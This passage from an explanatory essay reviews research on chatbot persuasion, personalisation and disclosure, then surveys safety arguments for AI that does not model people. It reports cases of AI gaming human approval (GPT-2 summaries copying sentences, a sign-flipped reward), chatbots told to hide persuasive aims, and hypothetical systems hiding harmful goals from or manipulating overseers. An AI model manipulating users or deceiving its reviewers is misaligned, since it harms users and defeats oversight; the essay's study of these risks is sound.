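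Immediate corrections worked well. After the conversations with the unrestricted GPT-4o, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims reduced belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Someone misled in ordinary use would usually receive no such correction.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such a notice makes a chatbot less persuasive. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with the same chatbot. A control group saw no notice, a second group saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its persuasive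 goal.

Opinions moved by 12.6 points when people saw no notice and by 13.1 points when they saw the AI label. Disclosing the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but were not significantly angrier.

The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, already knew that they had talked to an AI. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Tomaino's finding, which depended on some people believing that they were talking to a human. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study by Boissin and colleagues that varied this belief and found similar persuasion either way.

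Other tests of warnings have had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) supports giving a short general warning before the conversation, though some participants in one of its studies were also told about the model's specific motives. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, telling people that an AI would try to change their minds did not detectably reduce its effect on conspiracy beliefs. People may be more suspicious of a chatbot ordered to conceal its goal than of one whose aim to persuade is stated openly. The 2026 disclosure experiment revealed the chatbot's aim, method and concealment together, so it cannot show which mattered.

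People may stop noticing a disclosure that they see every day, and a company can lie about its chatbot's purpose. Disclosure may also make people resist good arguments. If a health service disclosed that its chatbot aims to encourage vaccination, the chatbot's accurate information might persuade fewer people.

### Developers' thresholds and the missing measurements

AI companies have disagreed about whether to include persuasion in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. In the April 2025 version, it stopped tracking persuasion and chose to address it through other measures, including restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

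Google DeepMind took the opposite course in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

The stealth experiment and the low reply rate suggest that real harm depends heavily on how people deploy a model, which usage rules can address. But a company can enforce those rules only on its own services, and testing before release can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it. Neither usage rules nor testing prevents someone from adapting a small open model such as Llama-3.1-8B, which became about as persuasive as a leading commercial model after modest extra work.

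A test based on one conversation would also miss slow changes in what people value. Even the follow-up after 5 to 10 months measured opinions on the same policies, not the principles people use to judge policies. A year of daily advice could change how much someone cares about saving money or seeing friends without changing their opinion on rent control.

To measure such a change, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different assistants for a year or more and repeatedly ask them what they want and how they judge their own lives. The eight-week experiment shows that part of this design is feasible. The ethical problem is harder, because researchers can correct a false claim about a conspiracy in a few minutes but have no comparable way to restore a value a participant has lost.

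## How much does knowledge of the individual add to persuasion?

A chatbot can give someone dozens of facts without any information about that person. A user model might make the chatbot more persuasive by showing which facts, tone or appeal would suit them. Fitting a message to a person or group is called microtargeting, or psychological targeting when it relies on information about personality. To measure how much knowledge of the person adds to persuasion, an experiment has to compare a tailored message with a similar untailored one, but some of the best-known studies made a different comparison.

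### Advertisements matched to personality

Psychological targeting became famous through Cambridge Analytica, a company that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes how its chief executive promoted the firm's "ostensible success" at swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities. These claims came from someone selling the service, but academic evidence soon followed.

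In three field experiments, Sandra Matz and colleagues reached more than 3.5 million people with advertisements designed for a particular level of extraversion or openness (*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, 2017). Advertisements that matched the recipient's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. According to Stillwell, a co-author, a company needs only a single Facebook Like to target a potential customer.

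These are relative increases, and few people who see an advertisement buy anything. If 2 in 1,000 viewers would normally buy a product, a 50% increase would raise that to 3 in 1,000.

Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software could have produced some of the difference. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the software selects which members of it see each advertisement. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that targeting algorithms deliver each advertisement to a separately optimised mix of users, so two advertisements in the same test may reach different kinds of people.

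Suppose habitual clickers click on 4% of the advertisements they see and everyone else clicks on 1%, regardless of their content. If a platform shows one advertisement to an audience that is 20% habitual clickers and another to an audience that is 40% habitual clickers, the click rates are 1.6% and 2.2%. The second advertisement's click rate is 38% higher, although nobody finds it more persuasive.

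In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies but argued that they were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because the platform controls delivery. Experiments avoid the problem if researchers randomly assign who reads which message.

### What a profile adds to a political conversation

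Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest such test as part of their 2025 experiments on political persuasion. They randomly varied whether a chatbot had information about the participant, and they used that information in three ways.

The simplest method was to add the participant's opening position on the 0–100 scale, and their written explanation of it, to the chatbot's instructions. If someone opposed new nuclear power stations because of the cost, for example, the chatbot could start with the cost.

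In another method, the researchers trained models to imitate persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal details. These included the participant's position and explanation, and nine other items such as age, education, party and trust in AI.

In a random half of the conversations, the third method gave the same details to the model that scored the chatbot's draft replies for persuasiveness, so that it could favour a draft that suited the participant.

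On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and it never added more than 1 point with any method in any experiment. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounts for about 4.6% of a typical effect (2.3% to 6.8% across the confidence interval). Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction, about five times as much as personalisation.

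In an experiment published in 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and asked it to persuade them on political issues. The messages were broadly persuasive, but tailoring them made no significant difference, according to *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024).

### What the 81% figure compares

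The most widely quoted evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the published version of Salvi's study. In it, 900 Americans took part in ten-minute online debates against another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

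When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Raising even odds of 1 by 81.2% gives 1.812, which means that GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties.

When GPT-4 had six facts about its opponent, its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than those of a human who had no personal data. That figure combines any benefit from the facts with any advantage GPT-4 had over people in general. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than the same human baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49%.

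The 2025 paper reported that this smaller difference was significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) disclosed a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% (interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07), so the data are compatible with both almost no benefit from personal information and a doubling of the odds. The researchers now advise caution in attributing the advantage to personalisation alone.

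Some later work treats the larger figure as the effect of personalisation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) mention the human baseline when they review earlier studies, but then set their sample size using the 81.2% as the gain from personalisation, which converts to an expected effect of 0.33 standard deviations. The direct comparison would have given about 0.22, which takes more than twice as many participants to detect.

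Their own experiment gives little support for a large gain. They randomly assigned 835 participants to read about ten divisive political questions in either neutral texts or texts that one of four models had personalised using the reader's profile. GPT-4's personalised texts changed opinions no more than the neutral texts did. The experiment had no unpersonalised GPT-4 texts, so it can't show how much the profiles added, but it does show that tailored texts aren't always persuasive.

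### Tailored messages, advertisements and appeals

Studies of short messages have found more support for personalisation. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, a 2024 paper also led by Matz, tested messages that ChatGPT had written to match people's personality, political orientation or moral values. The messages covered consumer products, politics and health. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, tailored messages influenced attitudes and intentions more than untailored ones.

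Results for political advertisements are similar but modest. According to the 2024 version of Salvi's paper, advertisements that ChatGPT had rephrased to suit a reader's Big Five traits were slightly more persuasive than generic ones. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to such advertisements in three studies, and the targeted advertisements still had an advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

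*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compares personality-tailored advertisements written by a language model with ones written by human experts. Its first study showed 400 people advertisements written for readers high in openness or neuroticism. People with the matching trait chose the model's version 51.1% of the time and the human version 48.9%, which was not a significant difference. Because both versions were tailored, the result suggests that a company could replace its copywriters with a model, but it is not evidence that tailoring sells more.

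*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared appeals tailored to the reader with appeals tailored to the wrong person. About 650 Americans in each of two experiments read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and the rest were tailored to someone who differed on all four. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for young, left-leaning women with no religion.

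Wrongly personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in the first experiment, and correctly personalised appeals did better than generic ones in the second. Each effect is reported for only one experiment, so neither is firmly established. If wrong personalisation does make appeals less persuasive, a company with an unreliable user model could do better with generic appeals. Real profiles are seldom wrong about everything, though, so their mistakes would probably do less harm than those in the experiment.

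### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

Sensors can show how a person reacts during a conversation, unlike a profile compiled beforehand. Wei and colleagues tested whether heart-rate and pupil data from a virtual-reality headset made a chatbot more persuasive. Each of the 24 participants had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held, in replies of at most two sentences. The chatbot had access to the data in two of the four conversations.

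Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, access to the signals was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale, or about 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale. That is many times the gain in the political experiments, but because there were so few participants, the interval is wide, from about 1 to 18 points on the 0–100 scale.

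It is also unclear what caused the shift. When the chatbot had the signals, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and the researchers removed the signals and instructions together. With both, the chatbot asked fewer questions, using a question mark in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% without them. A more assertive style might persuade anyone, regardless of their signals. To test whether knowledge of the individual mattered, the researchers could have kept the instructions but given the chatbot another person's signals, much as Caffier and colleagues showed people appeals meant for someone else.

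### Why the results differ

| Design | Personal data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*: online advertisements | Personality inferred from digital traces | Matched with mismatched or unpersonalised | Up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases |
| Hackenburg and Margetts: political messages | Demographic and political details | Tailored with untailored | No significant difference |
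| *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*: short messages | Personality, politics or moral values | Tailored with untailored | Tailored messages more influential |
| Salvi and colleagues: ten-minute debates | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 with and without the facts | Odds 48.7% higher, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: political conversations | Opening position and reasons, in some cases with nine other items | Chatbot with and without the data | 0.43 points more on a 0–100 scale |
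| Meguellati and colleagues: advertisements | Openness or neuroticism | AI-written with human-written, both tailored | 51.1% against 48.9%, not significant |
| Caffier and colleagues: donation appeals | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | Correctly tailored, wrongly tailored and generic | A penalty for wrong tailoring in one experiment and a gain from correct tailoring in the other |
| Wei and colleagues: spoken conversations | Heart rate and pupil size | Signals and instructions to adapt, with neither | 0.57 points more on a seven-point scale |

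Many of the profiles in the table contain little information. Details such as age, gender and politics barely helped Park and colleagues' simulations predict survey answers, and a chatbot given only the fact that someone is a 40-year-old graduate has to rely on stereotypes. But a lack of information can't explain the small gain in the 2025 political experiments, where the chatbot had each person's own reasons for their view.

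The measured benefit of matching also depends on the baseline. Suppose a generic advertisement gets 100 clicks, a matched one 110 and a mismatched one 90. Matching adds 10% compared with the generic advertisement, but 22% compared with the mismatched one. A company deciding whether to collect personal data needs the 10% figure, since without the data it would use the generic advertisement. The 2017 field experiments included mismatched advertisements in their comparisons, so their largest figures may overstate how much a profile adds.

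A profile is also useless if the same message works best for everyone. Suppose half the voters move 10 points when they hear that a policy saves money and 4 when they hear that it is fair, while the other half move 4 points for the argument about money and 10 for the one about fairness. A campaign that sends everyone the same argument moves opinion by an average of 7 points, and one that sends each voter the argument that works better on them moves it by 10. If the argument about money moves everyone by 10 points and the one about fairness moves everyone by 4, both campaigns should talk about money and the profile adds nothing. Salvi and colleagues mention that researchers dispute how much people differ in their responses to the same message.

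A long conversation leaves room for more than one argument, even if the arguments differ a lot. An advertisement or a 280-character post usually makes one appeal, so choosing the right one matters more. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage of Salvi's debates, whereas the chatbots in the 2025 political experiments could fill several exchanges with facts. This would explain why personalisation seemed to help more in the debates. Salvi and colleagues suggest something similar. GPT-4's style hardly changed when it had personal data, and they suspect that it chose different issues to raise. Hackenburg and Margetts's results don't fit this explanation well, because they found no significant gain from tailoring single messages.

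Political opinions may be harder to shift by tailoring than purchases. Someone who has argued about taxation for years has probably heard the argument that suits them best, but may never have thought about which face cream suits their personality. But the way researchers report results exaggerates the contrast. An increase from 2 to 3 purchases per 1,000 viewers is a 50% gain but only 0.1 percentage points. This isn't directly comparable with 0.43 points on an agreement scale, but it is not obviously a bigger effect.

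Finally, the studies vary in size. The 2025 political experiments had nearly 77,000 participants, Salvi's comparison of GPT-4 with and without data had about 300, and Wei's had 24. Small studies often produce large estimates by chance, and pooling results doesn't yet solve this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, but the AI had personal data in only one, which came from Salvi's debates.

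### Do user models add little, or are the tests too shallow?

On one reading, knowledge of the individual adds little to a good general argument. The most precise experiment supports this. It tested three methods of personalization, including one that used personal data to choose every reply, and its interval excludes an average gain of even 1 point. A plausible reason is that a message's effect on one person is much harder to predict than that person's age or politics. If this reading is right, taking profiles away from political chatbots would reduce their persuasive effect by about a twentieth.

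The other reading is that the experiments tested poor user models for too short a time. Their profiles came mostly from questionnaires or a few inferred traits, whereas a real assistant may have months of conversations about someone's work, debts and quarrels, and a record of which suggestions they followed. It can also choose when to make a suggestion. The loan offer to the lonely man was dangerous partly because it came late in the evening after a bad day. None of these experiments let a system wait for a day like that, or learn over many weeks which approaches worked on a particular person.

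A small average gain can also come from a large effect on a few people. If a profile added 20 points for 2 people in every 100 and nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to harm the 2% of users who rewarded harmful behavior and to treat the others properly. The average gain in the political experiments can't show whether anything similar happened there.

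More data about a person might not make persuasion more effective. In the political experiments, the methods that used nine additional facts about each person weren't noticeably more persuasive than the one that used only the person's position and reasons. Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews improved predictions of survey answers but not of choices in economic games, so knowing someone's life story doesn't guarantee that their behavior can be predicted.

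For a single political conversation, the evidence favours the first reading fairly strongly. The evidence for that reading is weaker for short commercial messages, where several studies found a benefit but used less reliable comparisons. No comparable test exists for an assistant that someone talks to every day for a year, and it would be a mistake to apply the figure of 0.43 points there.

### What a chatbot still knows without a profile

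Even without a user's profile, a chatbot still has its general model of people. If that model accounts for much of the chatbot's persuasive power, an experiment that varies only the profile won't detect the model's contribution.

The chatbots without a profile also learned about their listeners as they talked. Someone who replies that they can hardly afford to heat their home has revealed their main concern and something about their income, and the chatbot can use both in its next message. A profile with the same information only lets the chatbot use it a little sooner. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having the information from the start, and the full benefit of knowing the listener could be larger.

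GPT-4o's conversations moved opinions by 2.94 points more than its fixed written message. Part of this gap may come from responding to the individual, but conversations also contain more information and hold people's attention for longer. To separate these causes, researchers could show some participants replies that the chatbot had written for somebody else with the same opening view. These replies would be just as long and contain as many facts, but they would address another person's concerns.

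## Why have some safety researchers proposed AI that does not model people?

Some AI safety researchers have considered withholding general knowledge of people from AI systems, as well as profiles of individual users. They were thinking mainly of future systems that would be much more capable than the ones in the persuasion experiments and might deceive the developers who test and control them.

### The behaviorist genie

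An early version of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that its designers prevent from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. A "genie" here is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a behaviorist genie might understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology but barely model human minds.

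Preventing the AI from manipulating its programmers was one of five aims. The others were to avoid simulating people in such detail that the simulations might suffer, to avoid creating suffering minds in the AI's other internal processes, to keep the AI from reasoning about distant civilisations, and to make it harder for the AI to improve itself.

The approved class might include a slightly better model of the programmers, enough for the AI to grasp some of their intentions but not to manipulate them. To enforce the limit, designers would have to detect every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model things that people influence, such as electricity demand, which depends on when people cook and go to bed. If human monitors had to approve each new subject, an AI that tried to model a new one every second would overwhelm them.

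Arbital calls this a very severe restriction because it would block obvious ways of teaching the AI what people want. Most of the other problems of building a safe genie would also remain. A sceptical comment below the article adds that developers would be unlikely to accept such a loss of ability. It argues that if an AI became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, something would be deeply wrong with it, and the flaw would probably cause other trouble. One answer is that developers may fail to find the flaw, and it might do less harm in an AI that knows little about them.

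### Why an audit should be independent

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI made a fuller case in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They were especially concerned about models of how people judge results, such as a program that predicts whether people will approve of a plan. People with limited time may approve of something they would reject after careful thought, and a system that aims for approval can exploit the difference.

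Suppose developers want an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. They first run it in isolation on data from invented cities, some of them quite strange, and it produces reasonable-looking designs supported by arguments and statistics. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether to trust it with the real city depends partly on whether it models people. If the AI knows about transit but not about its reviewers, its designs probably look good because they are good. If it also knows what reviewers find convincing, it may have optimised the designs to look good to them.

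Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose two systems each produce 100 designs, half of them sound, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones. The first system knows nothing about reviewers, and 20% of its flawed designs get past them. Reviewers approve 45 of its sound designs and 10 flawed ones, so an approved design is sound 82% of the time. The second system knows which mistakes reviewers overlook, and 80% of its flawed designs get past them. Reviewers approve 45 of its sound designs and 40 flawed ones, so an approved design is sound only 53% of the time.

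Knowledge of people might also improve the designs, for instance by helping the system predict where passengers will want to change trains. If it raised the share of sound designs from 50% to 80%, 82% of approved designs would again be sound. But the reviewers would have trouble telling whether this had happened, because they would approve 88 designs out of 100 if the designs had improved and 85 if the system had only learned to impress them.

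OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a real case in which approval did not match quality. The company asked paid labellers to choose the best of four summaries and trained a language model on their choices. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The labellers strongly preferred its summaries to the reference summaries written by people, but the researchers thought the reference summaries captured the message better. Copied sentences are quick to check, and the labellers wanted to work fast. The copying did little harm, since 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate. Still, the model had been rewarded for suiting the labellers' habit of checking quickly, which the researchers had not intended.

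A system with no model of its reviewers can also fool them. If developers reject each design with a visible flaw and adjust the system until its designs pass, they may end up with a system whose designs have flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it weaker than optimisation inside the system, which goes through far more iterations. Developers might revise a system 50 times, whereas a system with a model of its reviewers could test a million drafts on that model before showing anyone a design.

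The experiments with population-based training partly support this claim, because learners failed the tests more often when the population was large and selection was frequent. So a few rounds of human review would probably exert little pressure, while a company that automatically compared thousands of versions would exert much more.

### Errors in a system that knows what people want

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a bug may do more harm if the system knows a lot about people, because a system's behaviour depends on what it knows. Even developers with a correct theory of safe AI might make mistakes when they put it into practice. The simplest example is a reversed objective, which makes a system seek what it should avoid. With this bug, a puzzle solver would merely fail at puzzles, but a system with a detailed model of human preferences could seek out what people most dislike.

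OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in the same project. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded for text that people disliked. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of a term that limits how far the model strays from ordinary language, and the text stayed fluent. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

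Researchers have also reversed an objective on purpose. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts how a group changed a drug-design model's scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, the model generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, though nobody made or tested them. The reversal worked only because the system already had a model of toxicity.

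A model of human psychology could also make other failures worse. A system that had acquired a harmful aim could use the model to predict its overseers' mistakes, the loopholes they would miss and their reactions to its behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them. They also mention that outsiders might try to control the system by threatening what it values, and that its simulations of people might be conscious and suffer. They add that the system might develop parts with goals of their own, though they think human models raise this risk only slightly.

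### The worst case

Another argument for AI that does not model people is that its failures might be less severe. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses "hyperexistential" for outcomes worse than everyone dying quickly. Most badly chosen goals would not lead to such outcomes. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone for raw materials, but it would have no reason to make them suffer. A system has to identify a fate worse than death before it can seek one, and a complete description of human values contains the information needed to do that.

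Suppose a function V scores every possible outcome by how good it is by human standards. A single sign error could turn a system that maximises V into one that maximises −V, which would bring about the worst possible outcome. V could also help an extortionist, because the most effective threat against a system that cares about V is to bring about the outcome with the lowest score.

Yudkowsky considers making the system treat a harmless object, such as a piece of paper with a particular code on it, as the worst thing in the world. If the sign of its preferences flipped, the system would fill the universe with paper instead of suffering. However, a system that could design its own successor would probably remove this decoy, because it would realise that its own aversion was the only reason anyone was likely to produce the paper. He prefers to keep complete human values out of early systems.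 People who label examples for such a system could give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label, so that a reversed system would be less likely to single out the worst outcomes.

This could matter even if it barely changed the overall risk. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a one-in-a-million chance of causing something worse. Removing the second danger would lower the total risk only from 10.0001% to 10%. But that danger would account for about 91% of the expected harm if the worse outcome were a million times as bad as extinction, and about 1% if it were a thousand times as bad. The argument therefore depends on a tiny probability and a moral comparison, neither of which anyone can estimate reliably.

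OpenAI's bug prompted an online debate titled *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. One participant estimated a chance of less than one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed. The participant reasoned that such a system would probably fail to learn anything and its developers would switch it off. Others thought even a one-in-a-million risk of such an outcome was far too high, and one suggested checking code more carefully as an easy precaution.

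The low estimate applies to a system that starts without knowledge. OpenAI's model had already learned to write before the reversed training began, so it could produce fluent text of the wrong kind. The participant who gave the estimate agreed that the error was more plausible if developers inserted a goal into an already capable system, but doubted that they would build advanced AI that way.

Removing information about human values might also remove a safeguard. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering compares an AI indifferent to human values with a "near miss", an AI whose values are almost right. The indifferent AI might simulate tortured creatures whenever that was useful, whereas the near miss might at least know to avoid the worst kinds of agony. But a near miss asked to create happy beings, for example, might misunderstand happiness slightly and create beings with severe mental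 illness. The essay argues that this risk is close to zero if nobody tries to teach an AI human values, zero if the teaching succeeds perfectly, and highest somewhere in between. It leaves open which kind of AI is worse overall.

The worst-case argument applies to general knowledge of what people value, so deleting one user's chat history would barely reduce the danger it describes.

### The manipulation argument in four steps

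The claim about manipulation has more bearing on ordinary AI systems. It can be set out as four premises:

1. A system needs a good model of people to manipulate them in dangerous ways.
2. A system that has such a model is close to one that uses it for manipulation.
3. Developers can make a system useful and safe without such a model.
4. A system built without such a model will not acquire one later.

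If all four premises are true, building AI without human models would make dangerous manipulation less likely. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation about the proposal between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Garrabrant and Shah disagreed mostly about the third premise.

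The first premise is false for gradual influence. With many attempts and quick feedback, a system can learn what influences people without understanding why. The simulated recommender that polarised its users learned this way.

The premise is more plausible for a plan that has to succeed the first time, such as hiding a harmful aim from developers until they can no longer intervene. A failed attempt would alert the developers, so the system could not safely learn by trial and error. Shah largely accepted that a system with no knowledge of people would be unlikely to carry out such a plan, at least if it was only somewhat more capable than humans. Building AI without models of people would therefore protect developers from sudden deception better than it would protect readers from a feed that slowly changes their tastes.

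### How close is modelling to manipulating?

One reader of the 2019 post thought that "closeness in design space" sounded like magical thinking. As an analogy, the reader imagined Taylor, a police data scientist who wants to train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that they can concentrate on those. Hardly anyone would tell Taylor to stop because the model was too close to a system that attempts the perfect crime.

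The analogy shows that knowledge useful for doing harm does not by itself make a system harmful. But Taylor's model only produces probabilities, and a bug would only make them wrong. It would be more dangerous as part of a system that planned actions and chose the ones least likely to lead to an arrest. Some chatbots, such as the ones optimised for persuasion, already choose what to say by its predicted effect on the listener. A hidden sales instruction can also be enough to change a chatbot's aim, as in the experiment with company assistants. The second premise is therefore fairly convincing for systems that act on their predictions about people, but weak for those that only report them.

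By 2021 Garrabrant had changed the argument to emphasize how similar helpful and manipulative systems look to someone inspecting their internal workings. Garrabrant thought that with 20 years of effort, researchers might learn to tell a system that was thinking about physics from one that was thinking about people, but saw no hope of telling whether a system that was thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them. If a system had no legitimate reason to think about people, any sign that it was doing so would be a warning.

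Shah was more optimistic about inspection but agreed that it becomes harder when a system's proper work resembles manipulation. The police analogy does not refute this version of the argument, which does not depend on how easily a harmless system becomes harmful. However, this version supports a complete ban on modeling people much better than a partial reduction. A chatbot with a poorer model of people would still constantly reason about its users for legitimate purposes, and inspectors would still have to distinguish that reasoning from manipulation.

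### Can a system be useful and safe without knowing people?

Shah doubted that systems without human models could do many useful tasks. This is difficult, according to a comment on the 2019 post, because an AI could behave in an enormous number of ways. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want can rule out half of them, so twenty such facts narrow the possibilities to about one in a million. A very useful system needs a great many of these facts, and by the time it has them it understands people well.

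Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged much of this. A transit system is for people, so even describing the task requires some information about them, and an abstract puzzle can reveal something about whoever designed it. They also admitted that it is unclear how people would use a machine that proves theorems to bring about a better future.

Some tasks need very little knowledge of people. A program can learn the board game Go by playing against itself. Shah offered AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of scientific work without human modelling, and favoured steering AI towards fields such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. The third premise is plausible for specialised tools like these but not for a personal assistant, which could hardly help the lonely man with his debts without understanding something about loneliness and debt.

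Competition makes the restriction harder to adopt even where it is feasible. A reader of the Bensinger transcript asked why companies would use such methods instead of whatever gave the best results most quickly and cheaply. Shah replied that both speakers knew about these incentives, and guessed that Garrabrant would say every plan involves some hard step.

Shah's other objection was about safety. Developers may want to judge how a system reaches its answers, not just the answers, because bad reasoning can produce good results in tests and fail later. But people's judgements of reasoning carry information about people, and a system trained on those judgements will learn some of it. Shah guessed, using an admittedly made-up figure, that this feedback would increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, but would add about 1% in a marketing system, which already needs to know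 a great deal about people. Human oversight would therefore undermine the restriction most in the fields where it is most practical.

Developers of a physics system would have to choose between two risks. If they judged only its results, its reasoning might become strange and hard to understand. If they also judged its reasoning, it would learn about its judges, and they could no longer treat every thought about people as a warning sign. Garrabrant did not claim to know which was greater and wanted researchers to work on both, especially because few were trying to build AI without human models. Shah thought the oversight-based approach was at least a hundred times more likely to work.

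### Would a capable system rebuild what developers left out?

The fourth premise becomes less plausible as systems become more capable. In another online discussion, a commenter imagined an AI with a separate module for manipulating people, which its developers switch off. If the AI can teach itself to repair a machine nobody has invented yet, it can probably teach itself to manipulate people too. It would also have a reason to learn, since influence over people helps with almost any goal.

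Shah similarly argued that an AI that worked only on science would have a reason to study the outside world if it sought more resources. There it would find people and might learn about them very quickly. Shah therefore thought that leaving out human models might be the safer approach for systems somewhat more capable than humans, but for vastly more capable systems, Shah found it much more frightening than oversight.

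Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever. They might serve as a temporary step, for example by helping to invent brain-scanning technology that would make safer kinds of AI possible. The fourth premise would then need to hold only for a limited time and up to a limited level of ability.

Another reader of the transcript suggested a compromise in which an AI could perform physical tasks of any complexity but could model social thinking only up to the level of a five-year-old. This limit resembles the approved class of models in the behaviorist genie. Inspectors would still have to sort through some legitimate thoughts about people, so the compromise would lose part of the advantage that Garrabrant saw in a complete ban.

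Kumar and Garrabrant recommended deciding early whether a system should model people, because developers should either do it very well or avoid it entirely. They noted that an AI trained in a virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Chatbots learn from human text, so to avoid human models, their developers would have to remove knowledge the chatbots already have.

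## Can user modelling be removed from a capable system, and would manipulation fall?

Developers can remove models of people from a system in four ways. From mildest to most drastic, they can withhold data about individual users, suppress what a language model infers about a user during a conversation, remove a trained model's knowledge of people, or train a system without human data from the start. The first two remove only the user model, while the last two target the general human model.

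### Withholding data about the user

A chatbot with no memory or stored profile starts each conversation with no record of the user. A recommender without profiles ranks posts by date or overall popularity instead of the user's history. Companies already know how to build such products, and European law requires some companies to offer them.

Under Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. The legal analysis *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) concludes that this duty extends to advertisements, because recommender systems select those too. TikTok, as quoted by Social Media Today, says its unprofiled feed shows videos that are popular where the user lives and around the world. The feed therefore still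 uses the person's location, though not their interests.

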